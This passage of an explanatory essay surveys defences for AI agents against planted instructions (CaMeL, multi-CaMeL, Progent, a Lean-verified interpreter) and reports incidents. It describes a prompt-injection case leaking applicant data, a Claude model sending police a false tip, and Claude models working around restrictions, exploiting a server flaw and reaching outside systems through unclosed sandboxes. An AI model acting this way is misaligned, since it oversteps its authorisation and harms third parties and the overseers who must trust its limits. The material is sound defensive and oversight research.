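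*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares two systems that enforce rules on an agent's tool calls, APC and Progent. The comparison uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. No attack succeeded against either system. While under attack, the agent completed about 60% of banking tasks and 89% of office tasks with Progent, and 59% and 87% with APC. These figures don't show how much the rules reduced task completion, because agents also fail some tasks without restrictions.

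Another experiment in the study inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker, and tests whether the surrounding system blocks it. This is helpful because the result doesn't depend on whether the model resists the attack.

An agent can ask a person to approve actions that are too useful to forbid but too risky to allow automatically. Asking also reveals whether the user wants the action, which no monitor can work out from the action itself. However, *Bounded Agents* simulated the human approvals, so its results don't show what busy people would approve.

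### Keeping instructions apart from data

An assistant that reads strangers' emails and sends its own needs more than limits on files and addresses. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, controls where the assistant's instructions come from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program for the task. It doesn't see any emails, web pages or documents.
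2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step involves understanding untrusted text, such as summarising meeting notes, a second model does it. This "quarantined" model can't call tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks this information against security policies. One policy might be that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

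If the meeting notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a misleading summary, but it can't add an email to the program. Planted text can affect which planned branch the program follows, but it can't create a new one. The policies in step 4 are still necessary because an attacker might alter the data in a planned step, such as the recipient's address.

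CaMeL judges text by its source, so it doesn't need to recognise malicious text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, see this as the main advantage of the approach. They argue that when a defence inspects content instead, attackers find a new way around each detector, which is also what happened with virus signatures.

Reports differ on how much usefulness an agent loses under CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance. But Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the benchmark's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies in their tests, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. A firm reading such results should check whether the policies were on, because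 without them an attacker may still be able to change the data in a planned step.

### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but many products use several, with one agent assigning tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over to such a system, even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The system did so, but it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address because of an instruction planted in the database. One agent had treated the database text as untrusted, but the next received it as part of a request and trusted it.

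Schneider showed that a program watched by two monitors has to obey the rules of both. CaMeL agents don't combine this way, because each one decides separately which text to trust, and nothing made these decisions agree. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, any such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data lacks the guarantee.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five language models on an extended version of AgentDojo. The table also includes the other systems, but their results come from different tests and so aren't directly comparable.

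| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents, no CaMeL | 12.9% | Starting point |
| CaMeL in each agent, no policies | 0.2% | Some loss |
| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | 0.0% | Some loss, modest for the strongest models |
| Progent | 0% | 60% of banking tasks, 89% of office tasks |
| APC | 0% | 59% of banking tasks, 87% of office tasks |
| Garby and colleagues' agent, checks always on | 0.15% | About the same as CaMeL without policies on banking tasks |

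Using CaMeL in each agent removed about 98% of the successful attacks, so it is well worth using even without the full guarantee. It also stopped an attack from earlier research in all five attempts, but five attempts are too few to rule out a true attack success rate as high as 45%. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attacker who targets the gap between agents could succeed much more often, as the job-applicant demonstration shows.

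The penalty for multi-CaMeL's separation tended to shrink as models became more capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues think stronger models work better within its constraints. The penalty may keep shrinking, but the trend comes from only five models and doesn't include the penalty from policies.

### Proving that the monitor works

Any such design depends on the software that enforces it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss leaks because it follows only the steps a program takes, while a secret can also affect what the program doesn't do. The colleague's question about March raises the same difficulty.

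They therefore wrote their own interpreter for agents and proved a theorem about it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Roughly, the theorem is that a secret can't change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It covers every program the interpreter can run, including code that a language model writes during the task.

This doesn't contradict Schneider, because the interpreter enforces a stricter rule than "leak no secret". It labels every value that secret data may have influenced and keeps them all away from sensitive actions, even though some would have revealed nothing. The proof shows that this stricter rule is enough to prevent leaks. The proof is a check made before execution, but it applies to the interpreter rather than the agent, so the firm can change its model without repeating it.

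On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. A programmer can also explicitly "endorse" a piece of untrusted data so that the agent may act on it, which is close to the remedy Cohen hoped for. Someone still has to decide which data to endorse, but each endorsement is visible in the program, so a reviewer can at least find it and question it.

Some useful rules concern a whole run rather than a single action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express a rule such as "the assistant must eventually report back to the user." It adds a formal language for such rules and verifies them statically. CaMeL suits this approach because its plan is a program written before the first tool call.

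### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Software outside the model could block a purchase, because a purchase is a recognisable step, but whether a submission is destructive is a matter of judgement. A monitor could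 have blocked every form, but that would have included search boxes and left the model unable to use many ordinary websites.

Recording what an agent does is useful only if somebody reads the record in time. The tip was in the police's records, but the notification went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

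Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

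Most of these actions were what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An ordinary program that is denied access usually fails with an error message, but an agent may try another route. A restriction on an agent therefore has to cover every route to the forbidden result, or the system has to end the task when the agent hits the restriction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built for the company's own tests, that takes the second approach. If a model tries to escape a test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

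It is hard to judge how common such actions are because Anthropic didn't publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, and its review is still going on (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report. That is a good start, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, just as an antivirus company already knows a virus before writing a signature for it.

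Anthropic doesn't treat this as enough. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools catch such behaviour reliably. The drawback is that some of those evaluations deliberately used the internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute also no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

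### Sandboxes that were not closed

Isolating an agent protects people only if the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

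Finding these cases afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no other cases as severe as the four. It would have been far easier to test the sandbox before starting the model, by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. That test would have required no judgement about what the model might do.

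The evidence on correctly configured sandboxes is more reassuring. In recent tests inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. These results come from the company's own monitors, which could have missed something. Still, they suggest that a firm should check its sandbox's settings at least as carefully as it checks the model.

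### Harm through permitted actions

A perfectly enforced rule can also be the wrong rule. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a Univac computer that used the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of military rules that keep secrets from flowing down to people with lower clearance but let information flow up. In about 26 hours of computer time, he and an assistant built a virus that moved from one security level to a higher one. They exploited no flaw in the system, since the rules permitted everything the virus did.

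The office assistant could cause harm in the same way. It might send a customer a wrong price, or accept an invitation that the manager wanted to decline. More specific rules, such as one that checks every price against the firm's price list, can prevent some of these mistakes. But each new rule takes work to write and maintain, and nobody will think of every mistake beforehand. Rules also limit how bad a mistake can be, since an assistant that may send only ten emails an hour can't send a wrong price to 5,000 customers overnight.

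Human approval is supposed to catch what the rules permit by mistake, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Asking less often should help only a little, because most of them approved it even early in a session. Approval alone is therefore weak protection. For some actions, a delay may work better than asking for approval. If the firm holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, the manager can still cancel one after noticing a mistake.

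### Pressure to loosen the rules

Cohen expected cautious systems to become increasingly isolated, but an agent's users can also push for fewer restrictions. If security checks halve the number of tasks an assistant completes, its owner has an obvious reason to switch them off. Some software libraries have already switched off PyTorch's restricted loader for model files.

Garby and colleagues say that designers of information-flow systems also often relax the systems' guarantees to keep them usable, and that these exceptions are hard to audit. When such a system lets a value through, an inspector may not be able to tell a harmless exception from a real leak.

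More precise rules reduce this pressure because they interfere less with useful work. A firm that needs its assistant to email one new supplier can add that supplier's address instead of allowing all outside mail. It can also give each exception an owner and an end date, so that access granted for a single job in March isn't still in place in December.
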